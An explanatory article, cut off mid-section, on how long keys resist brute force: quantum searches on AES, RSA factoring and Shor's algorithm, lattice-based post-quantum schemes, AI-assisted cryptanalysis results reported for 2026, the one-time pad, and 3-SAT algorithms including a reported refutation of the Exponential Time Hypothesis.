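| Depth limit | Speed it implies | Machines for AES-128 | Total gates |
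|---|---|---|---|
| 2^40 layers in a year | 35,000 layers per second | 8 × 10^20 | 2^117 |
| 2^64 layers in a decade | 58 billion layers per second | 3 million | 2^93 |
| 2^96 layers in a millennium | 2.5 × 10^18 layers per second | 1 | 2^83 |

The totals come from Jaques and colleagues, and the machine counts are based on a version of their circuit about 2,100 layers deep. For the last row, NIST imagined qubits the size of atoms that exchange signals at the speed of light.

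Kotukh calculated that under the first limit, a single machine can search only about 2^58.6 keys in the time allowed. For larger searches, the quantum computer's advantage in gates stays at a factor of about 2^26. Searching for an AES-128 key takes 2^117 quantum gates instead of 2^143 classical ones, and searching for an AES-256 key takes about 2^245 quantum gates.

Even this advantage is smaller than it looks, because a quantum gate takes far more resources than a classical one. Quantum computers need error correction, and Jaques estimated that each T-gate, a type of gate that is especially hard to protect from errors, requires about 2^16 physical operations. Roughly one gate in eight in these circuits is a T-gate, so the search takes about 2^130 physical operations. That is 2^13 times fewer than a classical search needs, but each physical quantum operation is also slower and takes more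 resources than a classical one.

### Is AES-128 still adequate?

In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* (April 2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that a quantum search for an AES-128 key is impractical even under assumptions chosen to favor the attacker. He assumes that each quantum computer runs for ten years without a fault and completes an error-corrected T-gate every microsecond, so it can perform about 2^48 of them in a row. The machines use a 2025 circuit for AES-128 that is only 232 T-gates deep and needs 724 error-corrected qubits. Under these assumptions, the search would take about 2^47 machines, or 140 trillion, all running for the whole decade.

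Better circuits are unlikely to change this much. The circuit's depth and width account for only 17 of the 104.5 doublings in Valsorda's total cost, and researchers have cut that cost by only 7.5 doublings since the first estimate in 2015. Faster gates would help the attacker more, since the number of machines needed falls with the square of the gate speed. But an attacker with a million machines would need gates about 12,000 times faster than Valsorda assumed, each lasting less than a tenth of a nanosecond. Jaques predicted in the 2024 talk that a Grover search on AES-128 with the surface code, a leading method of error correction, "will never succeed."

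NIST takes the same position. It says in its published answers to common questions that Grover's algorithm will probably give little or no advantage against AES, that AES-128 should remain secure for decades, and that applications can continue to use all three key lengths. It advises against anything with less than 112 bits of classical security. According to Valsorda, the draft of NIST's transition plan also kept all AES key sizes. The final version, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), appeared in October and covers replacing digital signatures and key-agreement methods. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also recommends AES-128 for new systems.

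The US National Security Agency (NSA) is stricter and calls for AES-256 in CNSA 2.0, its rules for national security systems. Stern (2026) did not expect major revisions to the list of algorithms during the transition, and the NSA listed AES-256 again in a December 2026 memorandum, according to UA.News' *NSA outlines six steps for post-quantum cryptography transition*. The NSA wants a 256-bit security level throughout, as it did for top-secret data under earlier rules, and Valsorda doesn't read the choice of AES-256 as a warning about Grover's algorithm. If the NSA believed that quantum computers halve the security level, AES-256 would not meet that requirement.

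Attacks on many keys at once are a better reason for longer keys. Suppose four billion (2^32) people encrypt the same known block, each with a different AES-128 key. An attacker can compare the result of each test with all the ciphertexts, and will find somebody's key after about 2^96 tests. At the Bitcoin network's speed, that takes about two years. Designers can prevent this without lengthening the key. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, mixes a different starting value into the encryption for each connection, so an attacker can't check one test against everyone's ciphertexts.

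A longer key also leaves a margin if someone finds a weakness in the cipher. This is one reason Schneier generally recommends 256 bits, although he estimates that AES-256 is about 40% slower than AES-128. Researchers keep finding better attacks on weakened versions of AES. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack on a version of AES-128 with only 7 of its 10 rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, but the attack doesn't affect the full cipher.

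## Why can long keys fall to far less work than exhaustive search?

An AES key is an arbitrary string of bits, and unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher, an attacker can only guess it. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps another secret, and the public key mathematically determines the secret one. Anyone could calculate the secret key with enough time, so the system is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to do it. Cryptographers therefore say a system has n-bit security when the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, whatever the length of the key.

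RSA, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977, is the classic example. A user multiplies two secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product N along with a number e. To encrypt a message m, a sender calculates m^e and keeps the remainder after dividing by N. The user recovers m by raising that remainder to a secret power d and again keeping the remainder after dividing by N. With p = 7 and q = 11, for example, N is 77. If e is 7, then d is 43, because 7 × 43 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60. The message 2 is encrypted as 51, the remainder when 2^7 = 128 is divided by 77. Dividing 51^43 by 77 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Anyone who can factor 77 into 7 × 11 can work out that d is 43.

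A 2048-bit RSA key uses a 2048-bit number N that is the product of two primes of about 1024 bits each. Dividing N by every number up to its square root would take about 2^1024 divisions, far more than the roughly 2^399 operations the universe could have performed. A better factoring method needs only about 2^117 steps.

### The number field sieve

The best factoring methods for large RSA keys look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). In at least half of cases, one of N's two prime factors divides x − y and the other divides x + y. Euclid's method for finding common divisors then quickly gives both primes.

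Suppose N is 1649. The squares of 41, 42 and 43 leave remainders of 32, 115 and 200 when divided by N. None of these is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² leaves the same remainder as 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, 114² and 80² also leave the same remainder. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1649, and their sum is 194, which shares the factor 97, so 1649 = 17 × 97.

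This worked because 32 and 200 have only the small primes 2 and 5 as factors, and each appears an even number of times in their product. The remainder 115 is useless because it has the larger prime 23 as a factor. Most of the work in factoring a large number is finding enough remainders with only small prime factors, and such remainders become rarer as the remainders get larger.

The number field sieve produces much smaller numbers to test by working in two number systems at once, the ordinary integers and a larger system that contains a root of a chosen polynomial. The computer finds the useful numbers by marking the multiples of each small prime, much as the sieve of Eratosthenes finds primes. It then solves an enormous system of equations to choose a set of these numbers whose product contains each small prime an even number of times.

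The number of steps is roughly

exp[(64/9)^(1/3) × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)]

For a 1024-bit key, ln N is 710, and the exponent is 1.923 × 8.920 × 3.506 = 60.1. Dividing the exponent by ln 2 converts it to base two, which gives about 2^87. For a 2048-bit key, ln N is 1,420 and the exponent is 81.0, which gives about 2^117.

The work needed to factor an RSA key is subexponential, because the exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the key's length. Doubling an RSA key from 1024 to 2048 bits therefore adds only 30 bits of security, whereas doubling an AES key from 128 to 256 bits adds 128.

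### Security ratings and factoring records

The formula leaves out factors that matter at real key sizes, so the usual ratings are somewhat lower. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the ratings below and the work required for a newer attack that forges signatures without factoring N.

| Key length | Factoring, by the formula | Factoring, usual rating | Forging a raw signature |
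|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^87 | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2048 bits | 2^117 | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3072 bits | 2^139 | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4096 bits | 2^156 | 2^144 | 2^119 |

By NIST's ratings, an RSA key needs 15,360 bits to match AES-256.

Researchers test these estimates on challenge numbers that date from 1991. In 2020 a French and American team factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, using 2,700 years of processor-core time, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored the 862-bit RSA-260 in September 2026, mostly on graphics chips. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the work took about 4,900 chip-days and cost about $414,000. The sieve found 8.3 billion distinct useful relations, and the final system of equations had 656 million rows. AI coding agents helped speed up the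 software, but the mathematical method was not new.

The largest number anyone has publicly factored is an 896-bit RSA challenge number. Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to help factor it in September 2026. The work took about ten days on thousands of chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, and again produced no faster method.

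By the formula, factoring a 1024-bit number should take about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260, which would cost roughly $32 million at Lu's prices. A 2048-bit number should take about 90 billion times as much work as RSA-260 and cost nearly $40 quadrillion, around 300 times the world's annual economic output. Both costs are probably too low, because larger factorizations also need more memory.

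### Forging signatures without factoring

RSA also produces digital signatures. The owner of a key raises a number representing the message to the secret power d, and anyone can check the result with the public key. In September 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and Inria, a French research institute, showed that forging a signature is easier than factoring N for "raw" RSA, in which a device signs whatever number it receives. Cryptographers had assumed the two were equally hard.

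The attack uses the fact that raising numbers to a power preserves products. The signature on 15 is the product of the signatures on 3 and 5, keeping only the remainder after division by the public modulus. An attacker who has collected signatures on enough building blocks can combine them into a signature on any number made from those blocks. A 2007 variant of the number field sieve finds a suitable way to build the message from them.

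The attack broke a 1024-bit RSA key without factoring it, using 1,380 years of processor-core time, while factoring the key would take 500,000 to a million, according to Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). The attacker needs temporary access to a device that signs raw numbers. Most systems don't provide this because they add fixed data, called padding, before signing. Privacy Pass, which lets people prove to a website that they are legitimate visitors without identifying themselves, is an exception. Attacking it would take about 2^43 signed tokens, roughly the number of requests the network company Cloudflare handles in a day.

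In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers at the same two institutions, extended the attack to some padded signatures. Padding adds no protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the block that the device signs. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports a 1,600-fold improvement over the best known attack on such 1024-bit signatures. The agents' software also reproduced the earlier forgery with 3.5 times less processor time. One forgery still takes about four billion requests to the signing device (Antipov, 2026, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*).

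DeepMind's second result applies to attackers who want to factor many keys of the same length and can share part of the work among them. The agents' method cuts the work for each additional 1024-bit key by a factor of about 30. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure.

### Shor's algorithm

A large quantum computer would make longer RSA keys almost pointless, because it could factor numbers efficiently with an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor found in 1994. Like the sieve, the algorithm looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder, but it gets them from a repeating pattern.

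The powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 51, 25 and so on when divided by 77. The 30th power leaves 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 30. Halfway through the period, 2^15 leaves 43. Since 2^30 is the square of 2^15, 43² also leaves 1. This means that 43² − 1 = 42 × 44 is a multiple of 77. The number 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11.

For a real key, the period is far too long for a classical computer to find by listing remainders. Shor's algorithm finds it in three steps:

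1. The quantum computer puts the exponents in a superposition and calculates the remainder for all of them at once.
2. It measures the remainder. Only the exponents that produce that remainder keep any weight, and they are exactly one period apart.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, which makes the weights cancel except at values that depend on the period. An ordinary computer can then work out the period from one or a few measurements.

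If the period is odd, or the two numbers share no useful factor with N, the computer starts again with a different base. With simple arithmetic, the number of operations grows with the cube of the key's length. A 2048-bit key takes on the order of 2048³, or 2^33, operations. Doubling the key's length makes Shor's algorithm only about eight times slower, which adds about three bits of security.

It is difficult to build a quantum computer reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm on long keys. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week, assuming that one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that a cycle of error correction takes a microsecond.

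Further reductions followed in 2026, first for elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system in use. Its 256-bit keys have 128-bit security against the best published classical attacks, but Shor's algorithm breaks them too. Google estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could do this in minutes. Quantum.security reports that a paper from the company Oratomic described a version of Shor's algorithm that runs on only 10,000 qubits, each made of a single atom. Operations on atoms are slow, so small machines of this kind take a long time. With 26,000 qubits, the figure MindStudio highlights, the paper estimates a few days for an elliptic-curve key and 10 to 100 times as long for 2048-bit RSA. In November, another paper used AI to make the quantum attack on RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*.

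Nobody can run these attacks yet. The largest quantum computers have a few thousand error-prone qubits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*. But an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them once a suitable machine exists, so organizations have started replacing RSA and elliptic curves.

### Post-quantum schemes and their hidden structure

Post-quantum schemes are public-key systems that should resist quantum computers as well as classical ones. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain errors. A few hundred exact equations in a few hundred unknowns are easy to solve, but if each equation has a small random error, all known methods take an enormous number of steps. The problem can be restated in terms of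 lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The attacker then has to find the grid point nearest to a given point.

A table of random coefficients for all these equations would be very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which one row of 256 coefficients determines the next 255 rows, so the keys can be much shorter. Even so, agreeing on a key with ML-KEM-768 takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic curve, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum*. The structure that shortens the keys may also give an attacker something to exploit.

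SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, failed for this reason in 2022, after five years of public review. Its secret was a path between two elliptic curves, and its public key included extra information that the two parties needed to complete the exchange. The cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the path from that information. Their program broke the smallest version, which SIKE's designers had rated as hard to break as AES-128, in about an hour on one processor core.

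The same thing happened to the signature scheme HAWK in 2026, but this time an AI found the weakness. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would roughly halve the number of dimensions in the problem, but they had not found a symmetry that would break HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model found one. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a lattice expert.

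The number of operations needed to break HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Counted in logic gates, the work fell from 2^74 to 2^52. HAWK-256 is a small version meant as a target for researchers, and the versions proposed for actual use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026). These are still impractical to break, because the new attack is also exponential. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, and its short keys were much of its appeal. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. The attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardizing (Cryptography Engineering, 2026).

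### Anthropic's quantum attack on module lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. The most important one gives a quantum algorithm for module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA are based on. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the main claims come with a formalization in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

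CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, gives the running time. Leaving out smaller factors, it is

n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured block, k is the number of blocks along each side of the table of coefficients, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If k stays fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows slightly faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The best earlier attacks on these lattices took exponential time.

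The improvement appears only when n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256. They reach higher security levels by increasing k, which is 2, 3 or 4 in ML-KEM, and the new attack gets much slower as k rises. CIRG calculated that the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of both standards, which is more than 2^600 times what the universe could have performed. The older attacks are much faster at the sizes people use, since the smallest version of ML-KEM is supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, whose keys take about 2^143 logic gates to search.

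An algorithm that is better in theory can be far worse in practice. As a simplified example, suppose an old attack takes 2^143 steps at n = 256, and its exponent doubles whenever n does. A new attack takes n^(16 log₂ n) steps, which is 2^1024 at n = 256. The new attack matches the old one only at around n = 4,096, where both take about 2^2300 steps.

Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) estimates that the attack would take longer than the life of the galaxy, on quantum computers that do not exist. Thoughtworks, citing Cloudflare's analysis, says the attack would need more resources than the galaxy contains. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the method into a practical attack on systems in use.

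The result still changed what cryptographers expect. Shortly before the papers appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider these structured problems hard for quantum computers, and warned that researchers often improve an algorithm's constants. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, reports that after reading the main paper, Aaronson said the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources that larger k requires. Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

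CIRG recommended continuing the move to post-quantum schemes, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources. It also encouraged hybrids, which combine two schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. In a footnote, CIRG distinguished the Anthropic result from recent slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

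There had been earlier warnings about structured lattices. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), a polynomial-time quantum attack breaks Craig Gentry's well-known 2009 system for computing on encrypted data when that system uses the same kind of structure as ML-KEM.

Other alarming claims have turned out to be wrong. In August 2026 Daniel Simon, whose earlier quantum algorithm inspired Shor's, published a draft of a polynomial-time quantum algorithm that would have threatened even unstructured lattices. Nine days later, three researchers proved that the algorithm could not work and released computer-checkable code for their proof (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026).

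### AI attacks on weakened ciphers

Symmetric ciphers like AES have less mathematical structure for an attacker to use. They scramble data by repeating a simple operation, called a round, and researchers probe them by attacking versions with fewer rounds. For example, Mythos Preview found an attack on 7-round AES-128. It is a meet-in-the-middle attack, which saves time by storing a large table of intermediate results and looking up matches. In the earlier version, one stage had to try all 256 values of an unknown byte. Mythos found a way to compute a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attack can skip that guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but Mythos made up for this with several other optimizations.

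Developing the attack cost about $100,000, and two researchers needed nearly a month to check that it was correct. It is still impossible to carry out, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker, about 70 billion times as much data as humanity stores.

Mythos made a much larger improvement against LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds took 2^86 work, and the new one finishes in under an hour on a desktop computer. Like the AES attack, the new attack does not affect the full cipher.

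### The missing proof

Physics limits how many keys anyone can try, but a better attack may need far fewer steps than trying every key. Guaranteeing that a key is secure would require a proof that every possible attack takes too long, and nobody has proved this for AES, RSA, elliptic curves or lattices. For a family of ciphers whose keys can grow without limit, such a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. The proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal doesn't rule out faster attacks, because it covers only black-box searches.

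Confidence in a cipher therefore comes from skilled people, and now AI systems, trying and failing to break it. AES has withstood attack since 2001 and RSA since 1977, but RSA keys have had to get longer as factoring methods improved.

In early December 2026, the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by AI posed a significant threat to encryption. Google and Mozilla then announced they were moving away from P-256, a widely used elliptic curve. Just over half of the web certificates from November contain a P-256 key, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on the curve.

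Neither company appears to know exactly what the discoveries are, according to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026). Mozilla's cryptographers assume a substantial advance in attacks that run on ordinary computers, and think it could let well-funded governments pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. According to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the warnings followed unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from Anthropic's lattice papers. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that nothing in the announcements suggests a practical break of P-256 today.

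Rumors in late November that an AI lab had broken 2048-bit RSA did not prove true. No one has published a classical factoring algorithm that runs in polynomial time, and the factoring results Google Research released on 25 November are still subexponential, according to *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026).

### The one-time pad

The security of the one-time pad doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. The cipher uses a random key as long as the message and never reuses it. To encrypt a message by hand, the sender shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by the matching letter of the key, where A means no shift, B means one place, and so on. With the key QGZEBX, the message ATTACK becomes QZSEDH.

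An attacker who tried every six-letter key would find that QGZEBX turns the ciphertext back into ATTACK, but NVNAQE turns it into DEFEND, and every other six-letter string also has a key that produces it. All the keys are equally likely, so the ciphertext gives no clue which message is right. A laptop could try all 26^6 keys, about 309 million, in seconds. Even so, this 28-bit key protects its message against unlimited computing power, which a 2048-bit RSA key does not.

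An exhaustive search works against AES because its keys are usually much shorter than the messages, so only one key is likely to turn a long ciphertext into something that makes sense. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that the one-time pad is perfectly secret and that any perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

That requirement makes the pad impractical for most purposes. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in secret must first share a gigabyte of random key by some other secure route, and they must never reuse it. If two messages use the same pad, an attacker can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which removes the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had reused pages of their pads.

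The pad also doesn't stop anyone from altering a message. An attacker who knows that QZSEDH stands for ATTACK can change the ciphertext so that it decrypts to DEFEND. Detecting such changes requires a separate authentication code, and some of these codes are also secure against unlimited computing power.

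## Must a problem with exponentially many possible answers be infeasible?

A problem can have more possible answers than the universe could check and still be easy to solve. Most search problems include a complete description of what a right answer looks like, and an algorithm can use that description to rule out huge numbers of candidates at once. A one-time pad is different because an attacker has no way to recognize the right key.

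### P, NP and 3-SAT

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it solves every case of size n in at most about n^c steps, for some fixed number c. The class P contains the problems that have such an algorithm, including sorting a list and finding the shortest route between two cities. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if it has no fast way to find them. Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which is called the P versus NP question.

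The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT, in which the task is to find values that make a logical formula true:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or d) and (not b or not c or not d) and (not a or not b or c)

Each bracket is a clause with at most three variables, and each variable is either true or false, so the four variables have 16 possible settings. The first clause fails only when a, b and c are all false, which rules out two settings, one for each value of d. Each of the other clauses rules out two more, leaving eight settings that make the whole formula true. One of them has a, c and d true and b false. A formula with 400 variables has 2^400 settings, but checking any one of them is still easy.

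In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability problems like this one are NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into them. The translation produces a formula whose variables represent the contents of a computer's memory at each step of a program that checks a proposed solution. The formula's clauses require each step to follow from the one before and the program to end by accepting the solution. Any setting of the variables that makes the formula true therefore contains a solution to the original problem and a record of its check.

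Leonid Levin independently proved a similar result. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 problems are NP-complete, including finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would lead to polynomial-time algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

### How better algorithms move the physical limit

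If checking one setting takes one operation, trying every setting of about 399 variables uses up the universe's 10^120 operations. A clause with three variables has eight settings, and seven of them make it true, so a simple algorithm can pick a clause, try only those seven, simplify the formula and repeat. For n variables, this takes at most about 7^(n/3), or 1.913^n, steps, compared with 2^n for trying every setting.

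*Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) describes a faster version that first tries making one part of the clause true, then that part false and the second true, and finally the first two false and the third true. These branches settle one, two and three variables respectively, and the total work grows as 1.839^n.

Uwe Schöning's 1999 method is a random walk. It starts from a random setting, then repeatedly finds a clause that fails and flips one of that clause's three variables at random. If it hasn't found a solution after 3n flips, it starts again from a new random setting.

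To see why this works, compare the current setting with one that makes the formula true. In a failed clause, at least one of the three variables must differ from the solution, so a flip brings the setting closer with a probability of at least 1/3. If p is the chance that the walk ever gets one step closer, then in the worst case

p = 1/3 + (2/3)p²

because either the first flip is right, or it is wrong and the walk has two steps to make up. The solution that applies is p = 1/2. Each variable in a random starting setting is right half of the time and otherwise halves the chance of success, so on average it multiplies the chance by 3/4. The walk therefore succeeds with a probability of about (3/4)^n, and about (4/3)^n walks are enough. For 100 variables, that is 3 × 10^12 walks instead of 10^30 settings.

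*An Improved Exponential-Time Algorithm for k-SAT* (Paturi, Pudlák and colleagues, 2005) describes the method that holds the current record. The method first combines clauses to derive new ones. Then it goes through the variables in random order, giving each one the value that the clauses force on it, or flipping a coin if they force none. In effect, it sets about 386 of every 1,000 variables by coin flip when the formula is hard.

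| Method | Steps for n variables | Largest n for 10^120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every setting | 2^n | 399 |
| Trying seven settings per clause | 1.913^n | 426 |
| Branching on one, two or three variables | 1.839^n | 453 |
| Schöning's random walk | 1.333^n | 960 |
| Random order with forced values | 1.307^n | 1,030 |

These figures leave out smaller factors. They are also guarantees for the hardest formulas, and the algorithms may be much faster on others.

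The record for 3-SAT has barely improved since 2005. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026), every gain since then has been in the fourth decimal digit of the base or beyond. The latest, in July 2026, lowered the base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578, which increases the number of variables that 10^120 operations can handle by about 0.00005.

Other problems still allow larger gains, such as connecting all the points of a network with a tree that has as many endpoints as possible. For algorithms that use only polynomial memory, *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) reduced the work from 1.8619^n to 1.6991^n. With 10^120 operations, such algorithms can now handle networks of about 521 points, up from 444.

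### Worst cases and practice

Engineers routinely solve formulas with far more possible settings than these limits would let any computer check one by one. Chip designers, for example, use programs called SAT solvers to check that an optimized circuit gives the same outputs as the original. Some of these formulas have millions of variables. A formula with a million variables has 2^1,000,000 possible settings, but the solver may finish in minutes.

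Most of these solvers guess a value for one variable and then work out which other values that forces. In the formula with four clauses, guessing that a is true and b is false forces d to be true, because the second clause would otherwise fail. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination, which can eliminate an enormous number of settings. Vassilevska Williams and Williams note that solvers of this branching kind overtook the random-walk kind in the early 2000s and have been the fastest since.

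This method tends to suit formulas from industry, because a few guesses often force most of the other values. Researchers don't fully understand why it works so well, and they can't reliably predict which formulas will be too hard for it.

It can fail on small formulas too. A formula stating that 21 pigeons fit in 20 holes, with no two sharing a hole, needs 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It therefore has about 2.7 million times as many settings as the universe could check. A person can see that no setting works, because there are more pigeons than holes. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, with the kind of reasoning these solvers use, the number of steps needed to reach that conclusion grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A solver that can count can solve the problem easily.

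Researchers have also solved huge cases of the traveling salesman problem exactly. In 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues proved that a tour of 85,900 points was the shortest possible. The points were places a laser had to visit while making a chip. The number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits.

The proof never lists the tours. It finds a length that no tour can beat, in these steps:

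1. The computer allows fractions of roads. Every city must have roads adding up to two, but a tour may use half of one road and half of another. Finding the shortest such "tour" is easy, and no real tour can be shorter.
2. It looks for a rule that every real tour obeys and the fractional one breaks. For instance, at least two roads must lead out of any group of cities that doesn't include them all.
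3. It adds the rule and solves the problem again, which raises the minimum length.
4. When no more useful rules turn up, it picks a road and treats the tours with and without it as separate cases.

When the lower bound on the length of every tour reaches the length of a known tour, no shorter tour exists. The calculation took about 136 years of processor time.

Go programs and protein predictors give up that guarantee. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest a few promising moves and to estimate who was winning, so it looked at only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Nobody knows what perfect play on a full-size board looks like, but a program can beat every human without it.

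AlphaFold 2, from the same company, predicted protein structures in 2020 with a typical error of about the width of an atom. It had learned from the structures of other proteins and from related sequences, so it didn't have to try shapes one by one. Finding the best fold is NP-complete in simplified models of proteins, but natural proteins are much easier cases because natural selection removes sequences that don't fold reliably.

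### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

The record for 3-SAT, 1.307^n steps, equals 2^(0.386n). In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of UC San Diego proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that algorithms might lower the factor 0.386 but could never bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Formally, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in 2^(εn) steps. Hundreds of papers have shown that other problems have no fast algorithms if ETH is true.

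On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves the hypothesis, and Anthropic published a different one within hours. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) report in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both take at most

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than n itself, so for large enough formulas it falls below εn for any ε. If the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables, the log log n factor disappears. Both algorithms also do more than ETH ruled out, because they count all the solutions instead of only deciding whether one exists.

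AI models found both proofs. OpenAI's model produced its proof on 16 October, and a check in the proof language Lean was finished a day later, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm on the same day without human input, as Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports. The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, but it still refutes ETH (Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*).

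Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, felt vindicated and called the refutation "still a theoretical result." Impagliazzo would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it. Both spoke to the news agency AFP for The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

If the hidden constant in the running-time formula were 1, the exponent for a million variables would be about 967,000, compared with a million for trying every setting and 386,000 for the old record. The new method would overtake the old record only at around 2^560 variables. The real constants are much larger than 1.

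### How the algorithm works

Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a large sum. It divides the clauses into groups and gives each group a table of every possible setting of its variables, with a 1 if the setting makes all the group's clauses true and a 0 if not. Groups that share a variable must use the same value for it, and each check that two groups do so links them through one shared bit. For each combination of settings that passes these checks, the product of the table entries is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products is the number of solutions. For the formula with four clauses, the sum is 8.

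Adding up all the products directly takes as long as trying every value of the shared bits. The algorithm avoids this by arranging the groups in a square grid. Merging only within rows or only within columns doesn't work well, because the groups share bits along both rows and columns.

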